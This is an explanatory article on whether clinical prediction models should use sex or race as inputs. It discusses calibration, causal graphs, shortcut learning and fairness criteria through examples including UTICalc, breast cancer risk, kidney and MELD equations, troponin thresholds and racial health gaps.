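# When a clinical prediction model should use sex or race: causes of disease, stand-ins and shortcuts

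## What does it mean for a clinical model to rely on sex or race?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability of a disease. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that the patient has the disease now, and prognostic models estimate the chance that it will develop later. The facts can come from a few answers on a form, years of medical records or a single X-ray. Doctors use the probability to decide whom to test and treat, and hospitals sometimes use it to decide who gets a scarce service first.

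Many clinical prediction models use the patient's sex or race. Both are protected attributes, meaning that the law or common morality restricts treating people differently because of them. Some models take the attribute as an input, while others, especially those that work on images, can infer it even when no one has entered it. Researchers and doctors disagree about when using these attributes is sound medicine and when it is a mistake or an injustice, and much of the disagreement is about why the attribute predicts the disease.

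### From a risk to a decision

UTICalc is a small and typical model that estimates the chance that a feverish child between 2 and 23 months old has a urinary tract infection. About 7% of feverish children under two in emergency departments have one. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2018 version, which used the answers to five yes-or-no questions: whether the child was under a year old, was a girl or an uncircumcised boy, was Black, had a fever above 39°C, and had no other source for the fever. A logistic regression added up a weight for each answer and converted the sum into a probability. In 2022 the developers replaced race with the duration of the fever and any earlier infections.

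Children this young cannot produce urine on demand, so testing them promptly requires a catheter, which is uncomfortable. UTICalc recommends one when the risk of infection is at least 2%, its decision threshold. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a needless catheter does harm c and a missed infection does harm m, then testing a child with risk p is worthwhile when p × m > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (c + m). A threshold of 2% therefore implies that missing an infection is 49 times as bad as inserting a catheter needlessly. At that threshold, the 2018 model caught about 95% of infections (its sensitivity, or true positive rate), but it also recommended a catheter for about 65% of children without an infection (its false positive rate).

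All this assumes that the predicted probabilities are right. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk, so about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% should have the disease. Discrimination is the ability to rank ill patients above healthy ones. Its usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

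Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for each of 100 patients and a 30% risk for each of another 100, and that 10 of the first group and 30 of the second turn out to be ill. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC, counting ties as half, is only about 0.66. If every prediction is halved, to 5% and 15%, the AUC stays the same because the order of the patients hasn't changed. But a doctor who treats patients at a predicted risk of 20% or more will now treat nobody instead of 100 people. *From explainability to clinical actionability*, a 2026 review of AI for endocrine disease, warns that a model can have an impressive AUC and still get the urgency of a case wrong.

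A model can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated for every group. Suppose it predicts a 10% risk for each of 100 patients, and 8 of the 50 women and 2 of the 50 men are ill. The prediction is right overall, but too low for the women (16%) and too high for the men (4%). Adding sex to the model would correct both errors. This is the simplest argument for letting a model use a protected attribute, and it applies whatever the reason for the difference.

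### Input, encoding and reliance

The 2018 version of UTICalc used race as one of five inputs. Anyone could measure the model's reliance on race by changing that input, keeping the other four the same, and seeing how much the estimated risk changed. A 2020 version displayed an alert for children whose race alone had put them over the threshold.

Deleting the input need not end the reliance. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, explains why. A large record contains many variables that each correlate slightly with sex or race, and together they can identify the attribute with high accuracy. If developers train the model again without the attribute, it may reconstruct it from those variables and give much the same predictions. Five yes-or-no questions offer little to reconstruct it from, but an X-ray offers plenty. When Jones and Glocker (2025),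 in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained networks to read sex off medical images on purpose, the AUC was 0.98 or higher on two collections of chest X-rays and only 0.64 on a collection of retinal photographs. (The low figure may owe more to that collection than to the eye, since other teams have read sex off retinal photographs accurately.)

A model can encode a patient's sex or race without using it to predict disease. An image network turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called features, and its final layer uses a weighted sum of them to produce a risk. The network encodes sex or race if someone can recover it from the features. The usual test is to freeze a network after training it to predict disease, replace its final layer, and train only the new layer to predict sex or race. Success doesn't show that the disease prediction uses sex or race, because the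 new layer has its own weights. It may extract race from the same features from which the original layer extracts only disease.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) showed that a positive result proves little. On CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, the new layer recovered race from a disease network with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80. It did about as well (0.77 to 0.79) on a network trained only on everyday photographs, and reached 0.67 to 0.75 on a network with random weights. The X-rays themselves contain information about race, and almost any network passes it along. Encoding is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a model to rely on an attribute that nobody entered.

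The newest results support the same conclusion. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyzed features that six pretrained networks computed from 230,697 X-rays from a Boston hospital. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they subtracted the part of the features that a linear formula could predict from that characteristic. They then retrained a classifier on the remainder and measured how much its AUC fell for detecting findings such as fluid around the lungs.

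| Characteristic | How well the features reveal it (AUC) | Average AUC lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest to recover and mattered least. However, a more flexible network could still recover sex and race after the subtraction, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91, so subtraction had removed only the linear part of the signal. Kim and colleagues also retrained the classifier each time, so a small loss in performance shows that a classifier can rank well without the signal, but not that the original classifier ignored it. They also found that unequal performance does not prove reliance. The networks' AUC differed between racial groups by about 0.07 on average, and subtracting race barely changed the gap.

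### How an attribute and a diagnosis become correlated

Training fits a model to whatever correlations the data contain, and a correlation between sex or race and a diagnosis can arise in several ways. Epidemiologists draw these possibilities as causal graphs, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. *Causality matters in medical imaging* argues that these graphs make assumptions explicit, so that other people can check them. In this section, A stands for the attribute (sex or race), D for the disease and Y for the diagnosis in the record.

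- A → D. The attribute causes the disease, as being female does with breast cancer.
- A → M → D. The attribute affects an intermediate factor M, such as income, exposure or treatment, which affects the disease. In one of Jones and Glocker's worked examples, unequal access to health care makes a disease more common in one racial group.
- A ← C → D. The attribute and the disease share a background cause C. Place of residence may play this part: neighbourhoods differ both in who lives there and in how dirty the air is, so race can predict asthma in pooled records.
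- A → Y ← D. The attribute changes how doctors or databases record the disease. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, recall an algorithm that took future health-care costs as its measure of medical need, with the result that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.
- A → S ← D. The attribute and the disease both affect S, whether the patient enters the data at all. If doctors sent women for a heart scan only when they were badly ill, and men at the first complaint, an archive of scans would show more disease among women whatever the rates outside it.

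Who is included in a dataset can also matter without creating a correlation. The Framingham Heart Study, the source of an influential heart-risk score, recruited in one racially homogeneous Massachusetts town. Paulus and Kent note that its score can lead to over- and under-treatment of some ethnic minorities.

The causal effect of A on D is the change in the chance of disease that changing A itself would cause. The total effect combines A → D with A → M → D, and the direct effect is what remains when M is held fixed. A shared cause, a recording habit or a skewed archive contributes to neither effect. When one of these links A to D, the attribute is purely a stand-in (or proxy) along that route, because it predicts the disease only by being correlated with a cause. Race is also partly a stand-in on the route through M, since it would add less to a model that already had the patient's income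 and exposures.

The direction of a single arrow in a causal graph can change what counts as an effect of race. In the residence example, if race affects where people are able to live, through segregation, then residence is an intermediate factor and the dirty air is part of the total effect of race, but if residence comes first, it is not. The records could look identical in both cases. Jones and Glocker generalise this under the name "no fair lunch". They argue that for any training set one can construct opposing causal graphs that fit the data equally well, and that a model that is appropriate under one is inappropriate under another. So an expert has to supply the graph, and someone has to judge which of its arrows a model may fairly use. Evidence can still rule out some arrows. For example, heart disease doesn't change a patient's race, and better measurements, such as actual incomes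 or diagnoses confirmed by biopsy, can rule out more.

An attribute such as sex can help a model make a diagnosis even when it isn't correlated with that diagnosis, because it may change how the disease looks. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) point out in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* that hair loss follows a different pattern in women and in men. A model might need the patient's sex to interpret a photograph of hair loss correctly, even if the condition were equally common in both sexes.

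### Shortcuts

A model uses a shortcut when it relies on a correlation in its training data that does not hold, or does not help, where doctors use the model. The patients it harms are often atypical. Brown and colleagues mention men with breast cancer and dark-skinned people with melanoma, whose disease a model may miss because few of the cases in its training data came from patients like them.

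Most earlier work counted any reliance on a non-causal correlation as a shortcut. Brown and colleagues instead count reliance on an attribute as a shortcut when it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. Age, for example, is a cause of many chest diseases, but a model could give it so much weight that it overrides what is visible in the lungs. Brown and colleagues would call that a shortcut, even though the correlation behind it is causal. If race predicted asthma only because of differences in neighbourhood air, but still made the predictions much better for everybody, using it would be a shortcut under the older definition but not under theirs.

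Nobody can apply the causal definition without a causal graph. The newer definition requires only measurements of the model, but the result depends on how the user interprets "considerably" and which measure of fairness they pick.

### Three fairness criteria

Most measures of fairness between groups are versions of three criteria. In the notation used here, R is the model's score, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and | means "among patients with the same".

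- Independence, R ⊥ A: the scores have the same distribution in every group.
- Separation, R ⊥ A | Y: the scores have the same distribution among the ill of every group, and likewise among the healthy. Once there is a threshold, this means equal true positive and false positive rates.
- Sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | R: the same score means the same chance of disease in every group. A model that is well calibrated within each group satisfies it.

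Paulus and Kent give an example with two groups of 100 patients. A disease affects 20 people in the first group and 30 in the second, and a test flags 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy in both groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 16 | 24 |
| Ill and not flagged | 4 | 6 |
| Healthy and flagged | 16 | 14 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 64 | 56 |
| Share of the group with a flag (independence) | 32% | 38% |
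| Share of the ill / of the healthy with a flag (separation) | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill (sufficiency) | 50% | 63% |
| Share of unflagged patients who are ill (sufficiency) | 6% | 10% |

The test satisfies separation and violates the other two criteria. For its results to mean the same in the second group as in the first, it would have to flag about 55 members of the second group, which would raise that group's false positive rate from 20% to about 39%. No imperfect test can satisfy both separation and sufficiency when the disease is more common in one group.

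The choice of criterion depends partly on the causal graph. Independence would require a breast cancer model to give men and women the same distribution of predicted risks. Brown and colleagues, who studied age, chose separation over independence because age may well cause many of the findings in their X-rays. They think independence may be the better choice for an attribute with no known link to the disease. Sufficiency is most useful to a doctor who applies one threshold to everyone, because a predicted risk of 2% then means a 2% risk for every child.

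Separation and sufficiency both use Y, the recorded diagnosis, rather than D, the disease itself. If 20% of a group has the disease and clinics miss a quarter of those cases, a model perfectly calibrated against the records will put the group's average risk at 15% and still satisfy sufficiency.

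## Where does sex cause disease, and where does it stand in for something else?

Breast cancer is the clearest case of a disease that sex helps to cause. Most breast cancers begin in the small units of ducts and lobules that make milk. Women have many of these units, while men have only sparse, scattered ducts (Iftikhar, Burr and colleagues, *Male Breast Cancer*, 2026). Hormones produce much of the difference. According to Susan G. Komen, a breast cancer charity, high testosterone and low oestrogen stop a boy's breasts from developing at puberty. In the causal notation A → M → D, sex (A) affects breast cancer (D) through M, the breast tissue and the hormones that build and stimulate it.

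There is also evidence from people whose M changed but whose chromosomes didn't. The review *Progesterone from ovulatory menstrual cycles is an important cause of breast cancer* reports on 2,206 Dutch trans women, all recorded as male at birth, who took high doses of oestrogen for an average of 18 years. Fifteen of them developed breast cancer, a rate about 47 times that of Dutch men but only 0.3 times that of Dutch women. With so few cases the estimate is imprecise (27 to 75 times the male rate), and the treatment wasn't randomised, but an increase of that size is hard to explain without hormones.

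### Breast cancer: the right weight and too much weight

The American Cancer Society's *Key Statistics for Breast Cancer* puts an American woman's lifetime risk at about 13%, or 1 in 8. The society's *Key Statistics for Breast Cancer in Men* (2025) puts a man's at about 1 in 755, roughly a hundredth of that, while Komen gives 1 in 1,000. The society expects 321,910 new invasive cases in women in 2026, and Komen expects 2,670 new cases in men, about 0.8% of the total.

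Bayes' theorem shows what a model loses by ignoring a gap like this. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of the women and 0.01% of the men in a group have breast cancer, and that an examination turns up a finding 50 times as common in people with the cancer as in people without it (a likelihood ratio of 50). To get the odds of disease after the finding, we multiply the odds before it by this ratio.

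- For a woman, 1/99 × 50 ≈ 0.505, which is a probability of about 34%.
- For a man, 1/9,999 × 50 ≈ 0.005, which is a probability of about 0.5%.

If the model were used on equal numbers of men and women without sex as an input, it would start everyone at a risk of 0.505% and raise that to about 20% for anyone with the finding. An estimate of 20% is much too low for women with the finding and forty times too high for men with it. For this reason, Brown and colleagues accept that sex can be a justifiable input for breast cancer. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) uses the disease as its extreme example of a difference between groups that an accurate model has to reproduce.

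A model can give sex the right weight and still miss nearly every man who has the disease. Suppose doctors take a biopsy when the risk reaches 2%. A woman reaches that threshold with a finding whose likelihood ratio is about 2, while a man needs one of about 200. Every woman with the finding in the example would get a biopsy, but no man with it would, even if he had cancer. The model is calibrated for both sexes and so satisfies sufficiency, but it badly violates separation.

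A model can also rely too heavily on sex. If it has seen very few male cases, it may learn to give the evidence itself too little weight when the patient is a man. If it treated the same finding as having a ratio of 5 in men, it would report a risk of 0.05%, a tenth of the correct figure. A doctor could then decide against a biopsy even when the evidence was strong enough to justify one.

People already make something like this mistake without a model. Iftikhar and colleagues report that men typically wait six to nine months after symptoms begin before seeing a doctor, and that some symptoms are mistaken for benign breast enlargement. By diagnosis, nearly half of the men have cancer in the armpit lymph nodes. *Clinical, therapeutic and prognostic differences between male and female patients* (Graf, Gerken and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,510 men with 307,634 women in German cancer registries.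 The men had more advanced disease and received less treatment. For instance, among patients with an indication for chemotherapy, 50.5% of the men and 62% of the women received it.

Five years after diagnosis, 69.6% of the men and 80.4% of the women were alive. After adjusting for age, stage and tumour type, the men had a 32% higher risk of death, and adjusting for treatment as well made no significant difference. Some of the gap is unrelated to breast cancer, because men generally die earlier than women. When Graf and colleagues compared each sex with the general population of the same sex and age, the survival gap shrank from about 11 percentage points to 5. However, the cancer also came back more often in men (17.9% against 10.8%), which a shorter life expectancy wouldn't explain. *Delayed presentation, diagnosis, and psychosocial aspects of male breast cancer*, by contrast, states that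 men do about as well as women of the same age and stage, so it is still unclear whether men have a worse prognosis once these are taken into account. A prognostic model trained on such records would use being male to predict an early death, but couldn't separate the effect of tumour biology from that of late diagnosis.

Leaving men out of the data doesn't solve the problem either. *Prediction models for hormone receptor status in female breast cancer* describes models trained on microscope images of 1,085 women's tumours to predict whether a tumour has receptors for oestrogen or progesterone, which determines the treatment. The AUCs were 0.78 for oestrogen and 0.80 for progesterone on images from other women, but 0.66 and 0.63 on 245 images from men. The oestrogen figure for men is very uncertain (±0.14), probably because over 90% of male tumours have that receptor, leaving few without it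 for comparison. The progesterone figure is firmer and suggests that the same tumour type looks somewhat different in men. Developers often can't check whether their model works in men. Pouplier, Sharma and colleagues, in *Validation of a deep learning-based AI model for breast cancer risk stratification*, had no men in their data and say the method would need separate validation before being used on men.

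Sex is also a coarse guide to breast cancer risk among men. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Male Breast Cancer* lists radiation, high oestrogen levels, family history and BRCA2 mutations as risk factors. Iftikhar and colleagues cite a study of mammography in high-risk men that found 4.9 cancers per 1,000 examinations, about the rate in women at average risk. A model that included sex but not these other risk factors would greatly underestimate such men's risk.

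### When sex corrects a measurement: kidneys and livers

Kidney equations include sex because the same blood test result means different things in women and men, not because women's kidneys are more or less likely to fail.

Kidney function is hard to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that muscle makes at a fairly steady rate and the kidneys filter out. In a stable patient, the kidneys remove as much as the muscles make, which gives roughly

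creatinine in the blood ≈ production by muscle ÷ filtration rate.

A high creatinine level can mean weak kidneys or a lot of muscle. Men have more muscle on average, so an equation that uses creatinine without measuring muscle needs to include sex to adjust for the difference. Sex affects the test result through muscle, even if it has no effect on kidney disease.

The standard American equation, which dates from 2021 (the revision that removed race), shows how much hangs on this. For a creatinine level above 0.9 mg/dL it reads:

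- for men, 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age
- for women, 142 × (creatinine / 0.7)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age × 1.012

At age 50 and a creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL, a man's estimated kidney filtration rate is 67 and a woman's is 50 (in millilitres per minute, scaled to a standard body surface area). A rate that stays below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease, so the same blood result puts the woman below the threshold but not the man. That is correct for the average man and woman, but may well be wrong for a woman who lifts weights or a man whose muscles have wasted during a long illness. The error is dangerous for the man because his kidneys will look healthier than they are.

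An alternative marker, cystatin C, is a small protein that nearly all cells make, so its level depends much less on muscle than creatinine does. In the cystatin C equation that American laboratories commonly use, a woman's estimate is only about 7% lower than a man's at the same level and age, compared with about 25% in the creatinine equation. In 2023 a European consortium published a cystatin C equation with no term for sex, and it was at least as accurate as the equations in common use. This is good evidence that sex was mostly standing in for muscle. But obesity, inflammation, smoking, thyroid disease and steroid drugs can change cystatin C levels without any change in the kidneys.

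The use of creatinine also put women at a disadvantage when they were waiting for a liver transplant. The American transplant system ranks adults by their MELD score, which runs from 6 to 40 and estimates the risk of dying within about three months without a transplant. The score includes creatinine because kidney failure makes death more likely in people with liver disease. Since women have less muscle, a woman with the same kidney function as a man had lower creatinine, and therefore a lower score and a lower place on the waiting list. MELD 3.0, in use since July 2023, adds 1.33 points for women.

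The 1.33 points that MELD 3.0 adds for women offset roughly half of what they lose through lower creatinine. Under the 2021 kidney equation, a woman's creatinine is about 21% lower than that of a man of the same age with the same filtration rate. MELD 3.0 multiplies the natural logarithm of creatinine by 11.14 when the patient's albumin (a blood protein) is normal, so the woman loses about 2.7 points. The adjustment needn't equal the loss, because the developers obtained it by fitting the score to deaths on the waiting list, and creatinine behaves differently in patients with advanced liver disease. In their tests, MELD 3.0 moved a net 8.8% of the patients who died into a higher priority tier, with the largest gains among women. A simulation of the whole waiting list gave 7,788 deaths, against 7,850 under the previous score. That gain is small, but the main purpose was to distribute livers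 more fairly.

Women on the list have a second disadvantage. They are smaller on average, and surgeons often can't use a large liver in a small body, so fewer of the available organs suit them. Giving every woman extra points helps with this too, but it helps a tall woman as much as a short one and does nothing for a short man. Sex is standing in for height here, and hospitals already know every candidate's height, so the score could use it directly without any new data.

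### Heart attacks in women: biology or care?

Injured heart muscle leaks a protein called troponin into the blood. Doctors diagnose a heart attack partly from a troponin level above the 99th percentile of healthy people, and on some tests that percentile is about twice as high in men as in women. One common explanation is that men have larger hearts. The Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction, which four cardiology bodies issued in August 2026, uses separate thresholds for men and women to define heart injury (summarised in Nedungadi, *Top Things to Know*, 2026). One of its chairs says the aim is to avoid "systematic bias and underdiagnosis in female patients" (quoted in American College of Cardiology, *Global CV Societies Release Updated Universal Definition of MI*, 2026).

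The largest trial evidence comes from High-STEACS, which ran in ten Scottish hospitals from 2013. Every hospital began with an older troponin test and a single threshold of 40 or 50 ng/L for both sexes. The researchers then randomised the hospitals to switch early or late to a more sensitive test, with thresholds of 16 ng/L for women and 34 ng/L for men. Laboratories ran both tests on all 48,282 patients but showed doctors only one result, so the researchers could identify the patients the old test had missed. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Lee, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) breaks down the results by sex.

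| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Heart injury by the old test | 3,521 (16%) | 5,068 (20%) |
| Heart injury by the new test and thresholds | 4,991 (22%) | 5,369 (21%) |
| Newly identified patients | 1,470 | 301 |
| Heart attack or cardiovascular death within a year, newly identified | 13% | 14% |
| The same, patients below their threshold | 2% | 3% |

Lee and colleagues are somewhat reassured by the nearly equal rates of injury, 22% and 21%. This is weak support, because women and men who come to hospital with chest pain may not be equally ill. The last two rows are better evidence. Women and men had about the same later risk after a newly positive result, and also after a negative one, as sufficiency requires.

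Finding these patients did not clearly help them at first. Shah, Anand and colleagues (2018), in *High-sensitivity troponin in the evaluation of patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome*, compared newly identified patients from before the switch, whose doctors never saw the positive result, with those from after it. Within a year, 15% of the earlier group and 12% of the later group had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease, with no detectable difference after adjustment (odds ratio 1.10, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.61). At five years, Lee, Doudesis and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of a high sensitivity cardiac troponin I assay*, found that the share who had a heart attack or died of any cause was lower after the switch, at 54% compared with 63% before it (hazard ratio 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.94). But this analysis was observational, and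 across the trial the benefit was clearest in patients whose heart injury was not a heart attack.

These results don't isolate the effect of using different thresholds for women and men, because the hospitals changed the test and the thresholds together. With the new test and a single threshold of 26 ng/L, doctors would have found only 569 of the 1,470 women. The lower female threshold accounts for the other 901. Their risk over the following year was 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.0% among the 569, so finding them seems to have been worthwhile. Lee and colleagues pointed to another randomised trial, CODE-MI, as the direct comparison.

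Other studies suggest that the benefit depends on the test. Shah, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) studied 1,126 patients in *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women* and found that diagnoses of heart attack in women doubled, from 11% to 22%, when a new test was combined with new thresholds. The review *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin* compares this with a Swedish registry of 12,489 patients, where sex-specific cut-offs raised diagnoses by 11.5% in women and 9.8% in men with no major effect on outcomes. *Sex-Specific Cut-Offs for High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin* reports a study of 2,734 patients that used a test for a different form of the protein, troponin T, and in which separate cut-offs for women and men changed the diagnosis of three patients.

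Heart attacks in women were missed partly because the diagnostic threshold suited men's biology better. A new threshold could correct that, but not the difference in treatment. Even after the switch, among patients with the classic kind of heart attack, 53% of women and 73% of men had an angiogram to look for blocked arteries. Age alone does not explain the difference, because women under the median age of 73 also received less treatment than men in the same age group.

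Biology may explain part of the treatment gap as well. Women more often have heart attacks from torn artery walls or disease of the smallest vessels, where opening a blocked artery is less useful. In the trial, opening arteries was associated with a much lower risk in men (odds ratio 0.51) and hardly any reduction in women (0.90), but doctors chose whom to treat, so the comparison may be misleading. The gap in statin prescriptions is harder to explain by biology. Statins appeared to help women as much as men, yet 31% of women and 41% of men with the classic heart attack received a new prescription, which looks like a failure of care. Gaps in care can also make the records less accurate. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the experts who reviewed the cases may have missed heart attacks in women because fewer women had angiograms. A model trained on those diagnoses would then underestimate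 women's risk, whatever threshold the laboratory used.

### What the sex field records

All these models take sex from a field in a record, which can hold the sex on the patient's birth certificate, their current legal sex, or their own answer on a form. An American study of 40,979 emergency patients with chest pain, which ReachMD summarised, used the legal sex field. Pouplier and colleagues took sex from clinical records and did not assess gender identity. These values are the same for most patients but often differ for transgender patients, for whom the prediction may be wrong whichever sex is entered.

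Based on the Dutch breast cancer figures, a model would underestimate those trans women's risk about 47-fold if it treated them as male and overestimate it about threefold if it treated them as female. Treating them as female is the smaller error and also describes their breast tissue better. *Frequency and outcomes of benign breast biopsies in trans women* (de Blok, Dijkman and colleagues, 2021) notes that hormone treatment produces breast tissue comparable with that of other women. *Breast and cervical cancer in transgender men* describes a Dutch cohort of 1,229 trans men, whose recorded sex at birth was female, who took hormones. Four developed invasive breast cancer. Their risk was also intermediate, lower than that of women who are not transgender and higher than that of men who are not.

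Adding "transgender" as a third value wouldn't fix this, because treatment varies greatly from person to person, and some people have neither hormones nor surgery (Jackson and Hammer, 2023, *Cancer risk among transgender adults*). A trans woman who has never taken oestrogen would have the same label as one who has taken it for thirty years, even though their risks would differ.

Intersex people, whose sex characteristics don't fit the usual definitions of male or female, raise the same difficulty. A woman with complete androgen insensitivity has XY chromosomes and testes, but her cells can't respond to testosterone. She develops breasts and usually grows up as a girl, but she has no womb or cervix. Entering her sex as "female" is reasonable in a breast cancer model but meaningless in a cervical cancer model. A screening system that lists a trans man as "male" will not invite him for cervical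 screening, even if he still has a cervix.

What to enter instead of sex depends on how sex affects the prediction. For cancer of a particular organ, the model needs an input for whether the patient has that organ. For breast cancer, it also needs the patient's history of hormone exposure. Where sex only corrects a measurement, body size or a better marker may be enough. UTICalc, the calculator for infections in feverish infants, already uses anatomy as well as sex, because it groups uncircumcised boys with girls. The answer is less clear for troponin, because a trans man on testosterone may have a healthy level between the male and female thresholds, and nobody has a well-tested cut-off for him.

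### Keeping sex or replacing it

The case for keeping sex is mainly practical. It costs nothing to collect, appears in almost every record, and for most patients provides a good deal of information about organs, hormones and muscle at once. Its replacements cost more and are often missing. Many laboratories don't run cystatin C on site, and few records hold a reliable list of a patient's organs. Removing sex without replacing it would be worse than either keeping it or replacing it. In the kidney example, the man and the woman would get the same estimate, about 58, which would suggest kidney disease in a man who probably doesn't have it and make the woman's disease look milder than it is.

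However, sex is a summary that is right on average but wrong for identifiable people. Frail men and muscular women get poor kidney estimates from creatinine, as do some transgender and intersex patients. A direct measurement is also easier to defend to a patient, because a doctor can test whether the patient's muscles make less creatinine, while saying "you are a woman" explains very little. Using sex as an input can also bring in patterns of care along with the biology, as the statin prescriptions suggest. A kidney marker that doesn't depend on muscle is less exposed to this problem.

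Replacing sex with a measured quantity also helps show why sex improved the predictions. If sex stops improving them once the model includes that quantity, it was probably a stand-in for it. If sex still improves them, it is less safe to conclude that sex was more than a stand-in. Sex may affect the disease by another route, or the new measurement may be imprecise and sex may still carry some of the information it missed. Either could explain the 7% adjustment for women that remains in one cystatin C equation but is absent from another.

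A clinic can use sex by default and pay for the direct measurement when the result might change a patient's treatment. KDIGO, the international group that writes kidney guidelines, recommended in 2024 that doctors combine creatinine with cystatin C, where it is available, for adults at risk of kidney disease. If a patient's creatinine gives an estimate of 67 with one entry in the sex field and 50 with the other, measuring cystatin C is far more useful than debating which entry is correct.

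## What does race stand for in a clinical model?

In a clinical model, sex stands for a patient's organs, hormones and muscle, most of which a clinic can measure directly. The right measurement to replace race is less obvious. Race in the record is usually the patient's own answer on a form or a clerk's impression, and the choices on the form differ between countries. Doctors have read that entry as a sign of income, address, treatment, skin tone or ancestry, often without saying which. Each of these explains a racial difference in at least one disease, so developers who want to replace race with something better need to know which one explains the difference they are modelling.

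### Income, neighbourhood and pollution

Black adults in the United States are more likely to have diabetes than white adults. But in one part of Baltimore where Black and white residents had similar incomes and lived in the same neighbourhoods, researchers found almost the same rate in both groups. This suggests that income and neighbourhood produce much of the national gap, although one district can't show which of the two matters more.

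Income and other socioeconomic factors often explain only part of a racial gap in health. In *American Dreaming?*, Americans rated their own health from 1 to 5, and Black participants scored 0.546 points lower than white participants of the same age and sex. Adjusting for socioeconomic status in childhood and adulthood cut the difference to 0.265. *Maternal Socioeconomic Factors and Racial/Ethnic Differences in Neonatal Anthropometry* found that the mother's income, education, marital status and insurance did not explain racial differences in newborns' size, except that income may account for some of the difference in abdominal circumference.

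A gap that remains after such an adjustment is not enough to show that genes or racism caused it. *The geography of American longevity* finds that places with a larger Black population have a lower life expectancy even after extensive adjustment, and interprets the remaining gap as probably reflecting discrimination and chronic stress. That may be right, but one year's income is a poor measure of a lifetime's wealth, and a better measure might shrink the gap further.

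A racial difference found in one place can also be absent in another. *Racial inequality in perinatal outcomes in two Brazilian birth cohorts* compared two cities. In one, Black mothers had a higher risk of having an underweight baby, even after adjustment for socioeconomic and biological factors. In the other, the mother's skin colour made no detectable difference. If a model were trained to use race in the first city, race would be a shortcut in the second.

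Lead poisoning is the simplest case of harm from pollution, since it requires exposure to lead. Black children in the United States have higher blood lead levels on average than white children, and old housing with lead paint is a major reason. A blood test measures the exposure directly, so a model that includes the result gains little from race. The effects of other pollutants are harder to isolate, as in the long argument over racial differences in average lung function. A pollutant can explain a gap only if exposure differs between the groups and does enough harm to account for it. In Louisiana, mostly Black districts had higher industrial emissions, but *Associations of COVID-19 Hospitalizations, ICU Admissions, and Mortality* found that air pollution did not consistently account for the racial gap in severe COVID-19.

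### Discrimination, treatment and skin tone

Discrimination is difficult to study because researchers usually have to ask people whether they have experienced it. *Racial discrimination in medical care settings and opioid pain reliever misuse* tested whether discrimination by doctors linked race to the misuse of painkillers among 3,528 American adults. Income and depression complicated the analysis because each could be a cause or a result of the reported discrimination. Adjusting for either one would hide part of discrimination's effect if it were a result, but leaving it out would exaggerate the effect if it were a cause.

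Births after the attacks of 11 September 2001 provide cleaner evidence. People whom other Americans took for Arabs faced a wave of harassment after the attacks. Women with Arabic names who gave birth in California over the next six months had more premature and underweight babies than such women had a year earlier, and other groups of women had no such increase. The women's ancestry was the same in both years, so genes can't explain the change. But the comparison doesn't measure how much lifelong discrimination adds to the gap between Black and white babies.

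In the 2000s Delaware paid for bowel cancer screening and for the treatment of uninsured patients with cancer. By 2009 the gap in bowel cancer deaths between its Black and white residents had nearly closed. Without a comparison state, it is unclear how much this spending contributed, but a gap that closes within a decade is unlikely to be genetic. A model trained on Delaware's older records would have kept predicting extra deaths among Black patients after the gap had nearly closed.

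Some models predict treatment itself, such as admission to hospital. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, used 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital. The share of visits that ended in admission was 43% for white patients, 29% for Black patients and 25% for Hispanic patients. The researchers reduced the 33 race and ethnicity entries in the hospital's records to five groups by keeping each entry's first word. They trained one network with race and one without it, and gave both the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and urgency score.

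Including race barely improved the ranking of patients (AUC 0.839 with it and 0.838 without), but it raised the predicted probabilities of admission by an average of 1.9 percentage points for white patients and lowered them by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients. If Black patients were less ill than other patients with the same recorded symptoms, including race corrected an error. If doctors were less likely to admit Black patients who were equally ill, including race trained the network to reproduce that disparity. Admission records can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show who needed to be admitted.

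Skin tone affects melanoma risk directly, because pigment blocks ultraviolet light. It can also affect disease through how other people react to it. *Genetic Ancestry, Social Classification, and Racial Inequalities in Blood Pressure* compared the genetic ancestry of people in Puerto Rico with the colour category (white, intermediate or black) in which other Puerto Ricans would place them. The colour category predicted blood pressure better than ancestry did, but the sample included only 87 people, so this is suggestive at most.

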